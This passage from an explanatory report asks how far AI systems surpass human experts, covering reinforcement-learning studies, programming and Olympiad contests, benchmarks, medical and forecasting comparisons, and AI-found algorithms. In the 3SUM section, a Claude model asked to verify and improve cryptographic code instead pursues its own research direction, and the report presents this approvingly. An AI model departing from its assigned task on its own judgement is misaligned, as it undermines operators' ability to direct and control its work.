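However, a model can fail 128 times on a problem it is able to solve. If its success rate is 0.24%, it has a 27% chance of solving the problem at least once in 128 attempts and a 91% chance in 1,000. Yue and colleagues allowed up to 1,024 attempts on some problems, so by their standard an improvement on such a problem could still count as sharpening.

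The distinction between sharpening and new reasoning matters much less in practice on longer problems. A model with a 30% chance of getting each step right would solve a 20-step problem about once in 29 billion attempts. If training raised its accuracy to 95% per step, it would succeed 36% of the time. Training would have sharpened the model at each step, but no developer could have got the same result by sampling from the original model.

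This explanation is incomplete, because Yuan and colleagues found that practice on single operations did not teach a model to combine them. The tasks may explain the different results. The problems used by Wang and colleagues repeat the same operation several times, so a model that performs it accurately has little else to learn. Combining different operations may require more than performing each one accurately. Similarly, a student who has learned to multiply can multiply five numbers without further lessons, but may not see that a geometry problem requires algebra.

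Wang and colleagues also found that Llama and Gemma models often lost accuracy on operations they had already mastered, while Qwen models lost much less. RLVR trains for a higher average score, which can rise even when a model gets worse at a few problems, as long as it improves on many. A developer who wants a model to beat experts at every part of a job would need to watch for such losses, since they may not show up in the average.

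### Learning from a stronger model

In distillation, a model learns from solutions written by another model, so it doesn't have to find a correct answer by itself. Yue and colleagues compared a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model with a version distilled from DeepSeek's much larger R1. The distilled version solved more problems than the original however many attempts each was given, so the researchers concluded that distillation can add reasoning that RLVR in their experiments did not.

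A small amount of such help can make RLVR more effective. Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, first gave a model 256 attempts at each training problem to find the limit of its ability. They chose 10 problems it solved only after many attempts and 10 it never solved, and had a teacher model write solutions for the first model to imitate. They then ran ordinary RLVR on problems of suitable difficulty, and repeated the whole procedure three times.

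The experiments used five models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, tested on two years of AIME problems and on MATH500. RLVR with a teacher raised the share of problems solved within 256 attempts by an average of 9.8 percentage points over the original models. Ordinary RLVR, without a teacher, lowered the share by 0.5 points. So RLVR can extend what a model can solve if something else provides the first successes.

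But a teacher is of limited use for surpassing experts. The strongest model in the world has no stronger model to learn from. Human experts could write the solutions instead, but only for problems they have already solved. Distillation is therefore better at spreading an ability than at creating one. It can still help the best system indirectly, as when DeepSeek combined its specialist models into DeepSeek-V4.

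### Discovering a different strategy

Making a known method more reliable, or joining it to another, still leaves out the step that people admire most in mathematics, which is finding an approach that nobody has taught. Sun, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *OMEGA*, separated three kinds of progress with automatically generated mathematics problems. Models trained on one set of problems and then took a test that differed from it in a particular way:

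- Some test problems needed the same method on a harder case. For example, models practised counting rectangles in an eight-sided figure and then had to count them in a twelve-sided one.
- Others needed two methods together, such as finding the greatest common factor of two numbers and finding the roots of a polynomial.
- The rest needed a different approach. In training, models could count the words they could make from a few letters by listing cases. The test asked for a general rule that would make such a list impractical.

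A version of that last problem illustrates the new approach. Suppose there are three letters, each available four times, and we want to know how many five-letter words they can form. Listing the cases takes a long time. It is much quicker to count all 3⁵ = 243 possible words and subtract the three that would use one letter five times, which leaves 240.

Reinforcement learning clearly improved Qwen models on harder problems that a known method could solve, although the gains shrank as the problems became more complex. It helped only a little when problems required combining known methods, and hardly at all when they required a new one.

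*RL Grokking Recipe*, which had several of the same researchers, reports a similar pattern in a model trained to write programs that simulate bouncing balls. After training, the model succeeded on some new combinations of conditions 60–70% of the time, up from almost never before training. The researchers suggest that combining is easier in programming because a model can often just join two pieces of code. But the model's success rate stayed near zero on problems with special starting conditions that produce perfectly repeating motion.

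Neither experiment rules out teaching new strategies with RLVR. The Manufactoria model learned a strategy it had not shown before, but it trained directly on problems that rewarded that strategy. In *OMEGA*, the models trained on problems that an ordinary method could solve, so the reward did not favor finding another. The evidence suggests that a new strategy is unlikely to appear as a by-product of practice on easier problems, and that developers need to reward success on problems where familiar methods fail.

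### Training on a model's own judgements

All the methods so far depend on a verifier or a teacher. For work that nobody can check reliably, developers would like a model to learn from judging its own answers. *On the Generalization Gap in Self-Evolving Language Model Reasoning* (Qi, Baby and colleagues, 2026), a study mostly by Google researchers, measured how well this works when a model receives no outside help.

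The researchers used puzzles about knights, who always tell the truth, and knaves, who always lie. Suppose Carla says that she and Dan are both knaves. She can't be a knight, because then her statement would be true and she would be a knave. So she is a knave, her statement is false, and Dan must be a knight. Adding people makes the puzzles harder, and each puzzle has a single correct answer that a program can check.

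The model wrote several answers to each puzzle and judged each one repeatedly. The researchers kept only the answers on which its verdicts mostly agreed, and trained it to prefer the ones it had accepted over the ones it had rejected. In other versions, the model could revise its answers, repeat the whole process, or move from easy puzzles to harder ones. The results below are for the four-billion-parameter version of Google's Gemma 3.

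| Training | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 31.0% |
| Own judgements, one round | 40.7% |
| Own judgements, with revision | 42.2% |
| Own judgements, repeated rounds | 44.1% |
| Own judgements, from easy to hard | 44.8% |
| True answers | 53.3% |

The best version of self-training achieved about 60% of the improvement that came from true answers, and more rounds brought diminishing gains. But after the model had trained on its own judgements, a single round with true answers raised its accuracy to about 53%. The model could evidently still improve, but its own judgements were no longer useful feedback.

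The gap was also large on the hardest puzzles, which involved six to eight people. The model solved 10.3% of these before training and about 20% after three rounds of judging its own answers. With one round of self-training followed by a round with true answers, it solved about 30%. A model's judgments of its own answers are presumably least reliable on the problems that are hardest for it, which matter most for surpassing experts.

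Larger models did better, at least up to a point. A model with one billion parameters gained only 0.6 percentage points from self-training because its verdicts were too unreliable. A model with 12 billion parameters that revised its answers after its own feedback reached 52.8%, almost as high as the 53.6% it reached with true answers. The gap could close as models improve, but 53.6% is hardly better than the smaller model's result with true answers, so the larger model may have been capable of much more. On a broader set of reasoning tasks, Qi and colleagues found only modest gains from self-training, and accuracy sometimes fell.

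These results do not apply to a model that can get outside information, for example by running code or carrying out an experiment.

### What small models can show about the largest ones

Most of these experiments trained models of 1.5 to 32 billion parameters for a fairly short time. Krishnamurthy and colleagues, for example, completed each reinforcement learning run in two to three hours on at most four graphics processors. The 450-step run by Yue and colleagues involved about 460,000 attempts, whereas DeepSeek's R1-Zero run, nearly two years ago, involved about 5.3 million and started from a much larger base model.

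Small models still have an important advantage for this research, because researchers who invent the task, or even train the model from scratch, can be confident that it has not seen the solution before. Nobody outside a leading laboratory can check this for a frontier model, and even the people who built the model may find it difficult to check.

Positive results are more likely than negative ones to carry over to larger systems. If a model with four billion parameters can go from never succeeding to almost always succeeding, it would be surprising if much larger ones could never do the same. But when a small model fails to learn a new strategy in a few hundred steps, a larger one might still learn it, or the same one might with more training. In the Manufactoria experiment, anyone who had stopped after 400 steps of the second stage would have concluded that the method did not work. Yue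 and colleagues leave open whether much more RLVR would eventually take a model beyond what its base model can do. Sun and colleagues cite the ProRL study, which found that longer training did so on some puzzles.

As a matter of arithmetic, a model of any size gets no signal from problems on which every attempt fails. But a stronger base model occasionally solves problems that a weaker one never does, which gives RLVR more successes to build on. Developers of frontier models can also run more attempts per problem and have more ways to give partial credit. The limit is therefore likely to rise as base models improve, even if RLVR by itself does little more than sharpen them.

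In October 2026, frontier models went further than any of these experiments by finding an algorithm for the logic problem 3-SAT that experts had widely assumed to be impossible. But such a result can't settle the dispute over RLVR, because the companies do not publish enough about their training to separate the effect of RLVR from that of the base model, the use of tools or the number of attempts. The small experiments can separate these causes, but their designers already knew how to solve the problems, so none of the experiments tested whether training can produce reasoning that no human expert has.

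## Contests and tests against human experts

In a contest, an AI system and strong human competitors attempt the same new problems, usually under the same time limit. Contests in mathematics and programming have given clear results, and in July 2026 an OpenAI system beat twelve of the world's best contest programmers. Results in medicine, forecasting and persuasion are harder to interpret, because AI systems were rarely compared with the best people available and the tests differed from the actual work.

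| Contest | Human competitors | Time | Best AI result | Best human result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematical Olympiad, 2025 | School students | 9 hours | 35 of 42 points | 42 points |
| ICPC World Finals, 2025 | 139 university teams | 5 hours | 12 of 12 problems | 11 problems |
| Mathematical Olympiad, 2026 | 666 school students | 9 hours | 42 of 42 points | 42 points |
| AtCoder finals (algorithms), 2026 | 12 leading programmers | 7 hours | 8,300 points | 4,300 points |

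### The Mathematical Olympiads

Contestants at the International Mathematical Olympiad are under 20 and write proofs for six problems in two 4.5-hour sessions. Luong and Lockhart (2025) report in *Advanced version of Gemini with Deep Think officially achieves gold-medal standard* that a Google system solved five of the 2025 problems within the time limit. It read the official problems and wrote its proofs in ordinary language. The year before, AlphaProof had needed people to translate the problems into Lean, a formal proof language.

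Google had prepared the system for Olympiad problems by training the model further on problem-solving and theorem-proving data, giving it access to a collection of high-quality solutions, and adding general tips on such problems to its instructions. Contestants prepare in much the same way, but they can't take a collection of solutions into the exam.

OpenAI also reported solving five of the six problems. In a statement quoted by Willison, the company said its experimental model had the same two sessions as the students and no tools or internet access. OpenAI ran this test itself and had three former medallists mark the proofs. Both systems did better than most contestants, but five students got full marks, according to the Pakistani newspaper Dawn.

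Luong and Lockhart say that the Olympiad coordinators who mark students' work officially graded Google's solutions by the same criteria. *A brief perspective from an IMO coordinator*, an online discussion, gives a less flattering account, in which company representatives reportedly walked around the closing party with laptops, asking coordinators to assess solutions on the spot. Normal marking involves confidential marking schemes, input from team leaders and discussion among coordinators.

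This criticism casts more doubt on the official status of the marks than on the proofs, which both companies published. One participant in the same discussion read the solutions to three problems and thought they would most likely earn full marks. The lack of formal rules for AI entries is a more serious problem. The Olympiad publishes a student's score even if it is zero, but a company whose model does badly can stay silent. If many companies enter and only the successful ones announce their results, the public record will make AI systems look better than they are.

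In 2026 two Chinese companies, Huawei and Xiaohongshu, reported that their AI systems got full marks, as did seven of the 666 students, according to GMA News' *AI catches up with humans to score 100% at top math contest* (2026). The companies received the problems only after the students had finished, and had to submit their solutions within a set time. Xiaohongshu says that the rules prohibited human help and that the organizers graded the work. Deedy Das, an American investor, gave the problems to four other models and said that they all scored the full 42 marks. His test was informal, but it suggests that the two companies' results were not flukes.

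The AI systems therefore equalled the best seven students in 2026, with the maximum score of 42. On a harder exam, the AI systems might have scored higher or lower than those students.

### Programming contests

The International Collegiate Programming Contest (ICPC) is for university teams of three. An automatic judge runs each program against hidden tests, and only a completely correct program counts. After a rejection, a team can try again with a time penalty.

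OpenAI's system solved all twelve problems at the 2025 finals, and the best human team solved eleven. According to a company statement quoted by Willison, GPT-5 and an experimental model both wrote solutions, and the experimental model chose which ones to submit. The judge accepted the system's first answer to eleven problems and its ninth answer to the hardest. The models could run their code but had no internet access, and OpenAI says it did not train any of them specifically for the contest.

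Lin and Cheng (2025) report in *Gemini achieves gold-medal level at the International Collegiate Programming Contest World Finals* that a Google system solved ten problems, which would have placed it second among the 139 teams. Several copies of the model proposed solutions, tested them and built on one another's attempts. Within half an hour, the system solved a problem that no human team solved.

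That problem involved a network of ducts that carry liquid to a set of reservoirs. Each duct can be open, closed or partly open, and the task is to fill all the reservoirs as quickly as possible. A program can't try every setting because there are infinitely many. Gemini's solution gave each reservoir a numerical priority. For any given priorities, a standard technique called dynamic programming finds the best setting of the ducts. The minimax theorem, a result from game theory, then implies that the answer lies at the priorities that constrain the flow most. These are easy to find because the possible values form a bowl with a single lowest point, so the program can repeatedly compare two places and discard the part of the range that cannot contain that point.

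All these techniques are well known, and the achievement was seeing that they applied to this problem. Reinforcement learning taught much smaller models to combine known skills in a similar way, but strong human teams could not solve this problem in five hours.

ICPC organizers confirmed that Google's solutions were correct but did not examine the system that produced them. The time limit did not restrict how many computers a company could use, so it did not ensure that competitors had equal resources. The 2025 finals are the most recent, since ICPC has scheduled the 2026 finals for April 2027.

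The annual World Tour Finals of AtCoder, a Japanese contest organizer, are a harder test because each division brings together twelve of the best programmers in the world. In the heuristic division, contestants look for the best solution they can find to a problem with no exact answer. In the algorithm division, they must find efficient exact solutions to mathematically difficult problems. In 2025 Przemysław Dębiak, a Polish programmer known as Psyho, narrowly beat OpenAI's system in the heuristic division, and the company's models were not good enough to enter the algorithm division.

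A year later OpenAI's system won both divisions easily, according to Understanding AI's *An OpenAI model crushed top human programmers at a world coding competition* (2026). The organizers had chosen a heuristic problem they expected to favour people. Dębiak guessed that people would have needed at least a few more days to match the system's score.

*OpenAI's AI beats every human at AtCoder, a top competitive programming contest* (The Decoder, 2026) reports that the system solved all five problems in the algorithm division and scored nearly twice as many points as the best human. The system had no internet access and ran a model comparable to GPT-5.6, with a small program around it that let it use more computing power. It solved A, B and C fairly quickly, but needed about three hours and several failed attempts to solve D, and longer still to solve E. None of the twelve human finalists solved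 C or E, but at least one solved D, which took the system longer than C.

OpenAI sponsored the event, but this probably didn't affect the result in the algorithm division, where programs either pass the tests or fail. Other companies' systems have also won at AtCoder. Sakana AI reports that its agent beat 804 people in a four-hour heuristic contest by finding a better method than the one the organizers had in mind.

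The AtCoder finals are the best evidence that an AI system can beat the leading individuals at a kind of reasoning. However, contest problems are unusually tidy compared with everyday software engineering, because each has a complete statement and a solution that an automatic judge can recognize. Epoch AI's *AI in math* reports that in September 2026 OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra led on mathematics benchmarks but not on software engineering.

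### How good were the humans on FrontierMath?

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks for comparing AI systems. FrontierMath, which Epoch AI created in 2024, is a benchmark of original mathematics problems from upper undergraduate to research level. Most benchmarks have no human score, so Epoch AI held a competition at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology in 2025 to get one for FrontierMath.

About forty people competed in eight teams of four or five. Participants needed a PhD, a very strong record in student competitions or similar evidence of exceptional ability. Each team had four and a half hours to answer 23 questions and could write code and use the internet, but not generative AI. OpenAI's o4-mini, one of the two strongest models on these questions, answered 22% correctly, compared with 19% for the average team.

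These percentages represent very few questions. o4-mini solved five, the average team solved between four and five, and the best teams solved about six. Between them, the teams solved eight of the questions, or 35%, including every question the model solved.

The competition probably underestimated what mathematicians can do. Sixteen of the questions came from four specialist areas, and no team had an expert in all four. Most teams were about half undergraduates. Survey respondents spent an average of 40 minutes on their favourite problem, so more time might have helped them considerably. On the other hand, Epoch chose questions that needed little background or suited the participants' specialities, so the model's wider knowledge would have helped it more on the whole benchmark.

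Counting a question as solved if any team solved it makes up for the missing experts, but it also gives people eight attempts where the model had one. Epoch concluded that a fair score for the competition was between 20% and 30%. It then adjusted for the difficulty of the questions and estimated a human score of 30% to 52% on the whole benchmark. But Epoch doubted this method, because the same adjustment predicted a score of 37% for o4-mini, which had scored 19% on the whole benchmark.

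Models have since scored well above this range. According to The Decoder's *Claude Fable 5 outpaces GPT-5.5 by 13 points on FrontierMath's toughest problems* (2026), Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 solved 87% of the problems in the first three difficulty levels and 88% in the fourth and hardest, scores that no team of people could approach in four and a half hours. Anthropic's earlier Opus 4.5 had solved fewer than 10% of the hardest problems.

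Fable 5 would not necessarily beat the best expert on each problem. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*, a typical problem takes a specialist several hours, and the hardest take days. The mathematician who wrote a problem could presumably solve it. Fable 5 clearly has a much broader command of mathematics than any individual, but a fair test of depth would compare it with a specialist in each area who had several days.

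Many FrontierMath problems also contained errors. Epoch AI's earlier analysis, *Less than 70 percent of FrontierMath is within reach for today's models*, reported known, uncorrected errors in 2% of the problems and assumed a rate of 10% to be cautious. Epoch AI's June 2026 update addressed errors in 42% of them. Scores on the two versions are therefore not comparable, and even a benchmark that experts write and check can have far more errors than its creators think.

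OpenAI paid for the creation of FrontierMath. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4* explains that when Epoch tested models on 48 of the hardest problems, OpenAI had access to 28 of them and their solutions, while Epoch withheld the other 20. That access could not have helped Anthropic's model, but for OpenAI's models, the score on the 20 withheld problems is the more reliable measure.

First Proof, a project by a group of mathematicians, avoids leaked questions by using unseen research-level problems, and lucky guesses by having specialists mark the proofs. *Humans outperform AI at this highly rigorous mathematics test* (Castelvecchi, 2026) reports that the best of the four AI systems in the second round scored 6 out of 10, while Scientific American's *AI scores a 'C–' on its hardest math test yet* says it got six or seven basically right. Castelvecchi's article appeared on the same day as the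 corrected FrontierMath, on which Fable 5 scored nearly 90%. Writing a proof that satisfies a specialist seems harder than finding an answer that a program can check. However, the two tests covered different problems and perhaps different models, and AI systems produced much more impressive proofs later in the year.

### Why the classic tests stopped working

In *RIP Classic Reasoning Benchmarks. What's Next?* (2026), Epoch AI considers the usual kind of reasoning test obsolete because the best models now score too high for the results to distinguish them from each other or from human experts. Such tests consist of text-only tasks that are easy to grade and that experts can do within several hours. Epoch's main example is GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions that remained difficult for unusually long.

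A test stops being informative before scores reach 100%. Suppose that 5% of the official answers are wrong. An expert or model that makes no mistakes will then score about 95%. A model that scores 97% has probably matched some of the official mistakes, perhaps because they were in its training data.

Leaked questions are a particular danger with old tests. Google's internal studies found that a version of its ICPC system would also have reached gold-medal level in the 2023 and 2024 finals. Those problems had been public for a year or more, so the system may have seen their solutions, which makes the live result from 2025 much stronger evidence. In October 2026, two models scored 100% on problems from the International Olympiad in Informatics, a programming contest for school students, according to Vals AI's *IOI* (2026). OpenAI's system had ranked behind five of the 330 students in the live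 2025 contest. The models have improved since then, but only a live contest can completely exclude leaks.

Epoch suggests dropping at least one part of the old recipe:

- Tests can include pictures. Epoch's staff laid out the parts of an IKEA product, labelled them, and asked models to find the step in the instruction manual that first used each part. The best models were right about 40% of the time, although people seemed able to do the task in well under half an hour.
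- Tasks can take much longer. A model might play a series of strategy card games and learn from each one, or write a compiler as good as those that programmers already use.
- People can judge the results, as they already do at the Mathematical Olympiad. A model could submit an article to a law review or enter a short-story competition.
- Problems can be harder than anything people have solved, provided that a program can check the solution.

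The last option needs no comparison with human scores, because a model that solves such a problem has done something no human could.

### Diagnosis

The strongest recent comparison in medicine is a series of experiments led by researchers at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center and Harvard Medical School, which the journal *Science* published in April 2026. They tested a preview version of OpenAI's o1, which was already an old model by then. Reason, an American magazine, describes three of the experiments:

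- The model read case studies and listed possible diagnoses. The list included the right one 78% of the time, compared with about 30% for physicians.
- It read five short descriptions of real cases and recommended what to do next. Two physicians scored the recommendations, giving the model an average of 89% and human doctors 34%.
- It diagnosed real emergency patients. At triage, when doctors know least about a patient, it gave the exact diagnosis or a very close one in 67.1% of cases. Two attending physicians, who are fully trained doctors, did so in 55.3% and 50%.

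The emergency experiment had the smallest gap but is the most convincing. Hospital records are private, so the model was unlikely to have seen them, whereas it could have seen published cases. Two other attending physicians judged the diagnoses without knowing whether a person or a model had written them.

The percentages would fit a sample of 76 patients, of whom the model diagnosed 51 correctly and the doctors 42 and 38. With so few patients, each percentage has a margin of error of about eleven points, so the model's lead over the better doctor could partly be luck. Two attending physicians also don't represent the world's best diagnosticians. The experiment suggests that an old model was at least as good as ordinary specialists at this task, and newer models may be better.

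Diagnosing from a record is only part of diagnosing a patient. Before the model read a case, someone had questioned the patient, decided which symptoms mattered and written them down. An emergency doctor also sees how ill the patient looks, and can ask another question if an answer is vague. A correct diagnosis helps only if it changes the treatment, and researchers can measure that only in a trial with patients.

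Patients may also describe their problems badly to a machine. In a 2025 experiment by Andrew Bean and colleagues at Oxford, about 1,300 members of the public read descriptions of medical situations and tried to work out what was wrong. When language models were given the descriptions directly, they named a relevant condition in about 95% of cases. People who consulted the same models did so in less than 35%, no better than people who didn't use them. The models were from 2024, but the experiment shows that a model's score on a written test can fall sharply when an ordinary person has to supply the information.

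### Forecasting and persuasion

In their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued that in some areas trained people are already close to the limit of what is possible. They predicted that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting geopolitical events such as elections, particularly if the people work in teams and have simple automated tools. They made the same prediction about persuading people to act against their own self-interest.

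ForecastBench, a benchmark run by the Forecasting Research Institute, compares models with superforecasters, people with an exceptional record of predicting events. It grades forecasts by Brier score, the average of (p − o)², where p is the forecast probability and o is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. A forecast of 80% scores 0.04 if the event happens and 0.64 if it doesn't, and someone who always answers 50% scores 0.25.

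In October 2025 the Institute reported a score of 0.081 for the superforecasters and 0.101 for the best model. It estimated, with a wide margin of error, that models would catch up around the end of 2026 if they kept improving at the same rate. The prediction had therefore held until then, but the scores are too old to show how superforecasters compare with the models of December 2026.

Even a clear victory for AI on ForecastBench would not quite refute Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction about geopolitics, because the benchmark includes questions on other subjects, such as economic statistics and the weather. A fair test would use only geopolitical questions and let the human forecasters discuss them as a team, with software to combine their estimates.

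The evidence on persuasion is more recent and less favourable to the human experts. In June 2026, Hackenburg and colleagues, from the UK AI Security Institute and Oxford, reported in *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* that AI was more persuasive than debate champions and nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations. Both groups are trained, so the comparison meets that part of the prediction.

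It's less clear that the result meets the other part of the prediction, which is about persuading people to act against their own interests. Changing someone's opinion in a debate doesn't make them act. Giving to charity costs money, but many donors are glad they gave, so it isn't necessarily against their interests. A strict test would require persuading people to do something they would later regret, which would be hard to justify ethically. The exact prediction therefore hasn't been disproved, but the more general idea behind it, that trained people are already close to the limit of persuasion, now looks wrong.

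### Why one good score is not enough

Two systems can both score 90% on a benchmark but differ greatly in reliability. One might always solve the same nine tasks out of ten and never solve the tenth, while the other has a 90% chance of solving each task. If each task is attempted eight times, the first system solves 90% of the tasks on every attempt, while the second does so for only about 43% (0.9⁸), assuming its attempts are independent. The first is also easier to use safely, because its users can learn which tasks not to give it.

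Epoch's tests of GPT-5 Pro, an OpenAI model from 2025, show that a model can solve different problems from one run to the next even when its score stays the same. GPT-5 Pro attempted the 48 hardest FrontierMath problems twice, with different software around it each time, and solved six in each run. Only four of those problems were the same in both runs, so it solved eight in total.

Capable models can also fail at easy questions. Epoch reported in May 2026 that GPT-5.5 Pro still regularly missed one question from a set of school arithmetic problems, and that some models advised walking to a nearby car wash to have a car cleaned. People fall for the arithmetic question too, and Epoch thinks models would usually notice such mistakes during a larger task. Rabanser and colleagues found that reliability has improved slowly, which gives more reason for concern.

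METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, measures how reliably models complete longer tasks. It times skilled people on a range of tasks, mostly in software, and uses those times as the measure of task length. It then estimates the length at which a model succeeds half the time, called its 50% time horizon, and the length at which it succeeds 80% of the time. In November 2025, METR estimated that Claude Opus 4.5 had a 50% horizon of about 4 hours 49 minutes but an 80% horizon of only 27 minutes.

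These figures predate the current models, which can do much longer tasks. According to Epoch, by May 2026 AI systems seemed able to do some software tasks that might take a person weeks, at least when somebody had specified the tasks very precisely. But even an 80% success rate is a low standard for many professions, and METR's method would need far more tasks to measure a horizon at 99%, because failures at that level are rare.

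## Research problems that experts had failed to solve

A research problem that has stayed open for decades is a harder test than any contest. In autumn 2026, AI systems found algorithms that most specialists had thought impossible, showed that the standard equations of fluid flow can break down, and proved the Riemann hypothesis. Human involvement ranged from almost none to weeks of close guidance.

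### A faster algorithm for 3-SAT

3-SAT is the logic problem of deciding whether some setting of on-off switches meets every condition on a list. Each condition involves three switches, for example "A is on, B is off, or C is on". Trying every setting of n switches takes 2^n attempts, so each extra switch doubles the work. In 1999 Russell Impagliazzo and Ramamohan Paturi proposed the Exponential Time Hypothesis, the conjecture that for some constant c greater than 1, every algorithm needs at least about c^n steps on the hardest lists. Novaknown's *Anthropic's AI-written ETH Proof Was Checked by Copies of the Same AI* (2026) reports that Anthropic counted more than 800 papers that assume this or something stronger.

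In October 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI each published an algorithm that refutes the hypothesis. Both algorithms need at most this many steps, where C is a constant:

2^(C · n · log log n / √log n)

The fraction log log n / √log n shrinks towards zero as n grows, so the number of steps eventually falls below c^n for any c greater than 1. But the fraction shrinks extremely slowly. If C were 1 and the logarithms were to base 2, the exponent would still be 97% of n for a million switches and would fall to half of n only at about 10^77 switches. The algorithm therefore has no practical use yet. It also leaves P versus NP open, because the number of steps still grows faster than any fixed power of n.

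Anthropic states in *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) that an internal Claude model found the core algorithm on October 16 with no human input. The model wrote 14 million tokens (word fragments), roughly as much text as a hundred novels. Anthropic's researchers then worked with Claude to improve the presentation. OpenAI's model found its algorithm on the same day, and a team spent ten days rewriting a first version that was "completely unreadable", according to a report in *Science* that Novaknown cites. Because the two companies' systems reached the same result independently, a single lucky run is an unlikely explanation.

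Both companies had their models write the proof in Lean. OpenAI's Lean proof covers a slightly slower running time than the one in its paper, with (log log n)² in place of log log n, but still fast enough to refute the hypothesis. Both Lean proofs count steps on a theoretical machine rather than an ordinary computer. In November, Carlos Toledo, an independent programmer using Claude, reported checks that connect the two kinds of machine.

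Anthropic had AI models compare its formal statement with the one in its paper. A volunteer, Totó Busnello, read both companies' formal statements by hand but did not compare them with the papers. Impagliazzo, Paturi and Ryan Williams of MIT are now leading a human examination of the argument. The computer scientist Lance Fortnow reported that other researchers posted simpler proofs within days.

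### 3SUM and shortest paths

3SUM is the problem of deciding whether a list of n numbers contains three that add up to zero, such as −7, 2 and 5. The textbook method sorts the list and then, for each number, looks for two partners by moving inwards from both ends, which takes about n² steps. The all-pairs shortest paths problem is to find the shortest route between every two points in a network of n points, and the standard methods take about n³ steps. Researchers had found small improvements for both problems, but nobody had lowered either exponent.

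Most specialists believed that nobody could solve 3SUM in substantially less than quadratic time. Computational Complexity's *3SUM and APSP and ETH, Oh My!* (2026) reproduces a draft written two years earlier, according to which the main evidence for this belief was that everyone who had tried had failed. In the case of P versus NP, there is a stronger reason to doubt that 3-SAT has a fast algorithm, because one would give fast algorithms for every problem whose solutions are easy to check. No comparable theorem exists for 3SUM. The refutation of the 3SUM conjecture therefore directly tests how far people's repeated failure shows that something is impossible.

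*Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP* (Alman and Vassilevska Williams, 2026) reduces the running-time exponent from 2 to 1.9992 for 3SUM and from 3 to 2.9995 for APSP. For a million numbers, the new exponent would save only about 1% of the steps in 3SUM, even if the new method had no overhead. The result matters because researchers had linked dozens of other problems to these two, and many of those now have faster algorithms too.

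The method starts with a different task, multiplying a tall, thin table of numbers by a short, wide one. If the tables are N by D and D by N, the product has N² entries. Suppose only N²/√D of these are needed. Computing them separately takes D multiplications each, or N²√D in total, while the standard fast method computes all N² entries. The new algorithm takes a fast method that Don Coppersmith published in 1982 and leaves out the operations that contribute only to unneeded entries. When N is large enough compared with D, this reduces the work to about N²/D^0.063. Researchers had already shown how to convert 3SUM and shortest paths into this task, in order to argue that the task must be hard. The same conversions turn a fast algorithm for the task into fast algorithms for the original problems.

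An Anthropic employee was using an internal Claude model to investigate open problems in cryptography, including a type of code that would be secure only if a related problem was hard. The model was asked to verify and improve the code. Instead, it developed an algorithm that solves the supposedly hard problem faster, first for typical cases and then for all cases. The session used 16 million output tokens and no human input.

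In September 2026 Anthropic shared the algorithm with Josh Alman and Virginia Vassilevska Williams, two experts on matrix multiplication. They replaced one part of the argument with known results, removed unnecessary algebra, added missing citations, and removed a method's reliance on random choices. They also extended the algorithm to answer questions about single entries not specified in advance, which refuted some cases of three more conjectures. After they finished the paper, Claude verified its main results in Lean.

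People had come very close to the same discovery. Vassilevska Williams had long believed that the three conjectures were false, and her student Shyan Akmal had tried essentially the same approach with other algebraic identities, without success. After seeing Claude's proof, she gave his unpublished notes from March 2023 to two publicly available Claude models, along with Coppersmith's paper and the paper that stated the conjectures. Both models refuted the conjectures in under half an hour, and a second prompt led each to the crucial algorithm within about 45 minutes. Without the notes, neither model succeeded in three attempts.

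She concluded that she and Akmal had been about an hour of Claude's time away from the result. This may understate what the internal model did, because she ran the successful version only once per model and chose Coppersmith's paper knowing that it contained the right identity. Still, the experiment suggests that the internal model's advantage came more from pursuing a promising idea that people had put aside than from having an idea beyond human reach.

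By November, people had found a different, easier algorithm for 3SUM. *3SUM Made Simpler (Without Matrix Multiplication)* (Chan, Itakura and colleagues, 2026) explains it in full in about five pages.

### The Navier–Stokes equations

Engineers use the Navier–Stokes equations to predict how air and water move. In 1934 Jean Leray proved that the equations always have solutions in a generalized sense, but nobody knew whether a smooth flow always stays smooth or can "blow up", meaning that the speed somewhere in the fluid grows without limit in a finite time. In 2000 the Clay Mathematics Institute made this one of its seven Millennium Prize Problems, each worth a million dollars. A solver can either prove that flows with no outside force always stay smooth (versions A and B of the official statement) or give an example that breaks down under a smooth outside force (versions C and D).

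OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) describes a proof of statements C and D of the problem. The fluid starts at rest, and a smooth force sets it moving. A vortex then spirals inwards and stretches until it is long and thin, speeding up as it shrinks. The main difficulty is that several terms in the equations must become enormous and yet cancel precisely enough to keep the force smooth. Otherwise the proof would only show that an infinite force can produce an infinite speed.

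OpenAI's staff did not simply give the problem to a model and wait. According to the company, they directed the search as follows:

- On September 1, 2026 they set groups of agents to work on every open Millennium problem and some easier ones. They gave different versions of Navier–Stokes to different groups.
- After about 50 hours, nearly 100 agents showed that the Euler equations, which describe a fluid without viscosity, can blow up with no outside force.
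- The staff then moved agents from the other Millennium problems to Navier–Stokes and gave them the Euler solution. They also switched to a better version of the model when it became available.
- They used Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, to collect the most useful ideas from each group and pass them to the others.

About 10,000 agents found the proof in 88 hours, writing about 130 billion tokens and sending one another 2.7 million messages. GPT-6 Astra then took 17 hours to write and verify the proof in Lean. OpenAI told reporters that the cost was in the "millions of dollars", according to Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026).

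Tristan Buckmaster, a mathematician at New York University, credits Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa with the basic idea behind the approach. They had spent several years constructing blowups that depend on an outside force, although their forces were not smooth. Scientific American reports that Buckmaster took up this approach about a year earlier with Alpöge and language models. Progress was slow until August 15, when they obtained a blowup for the Euler equations with a smooth force.

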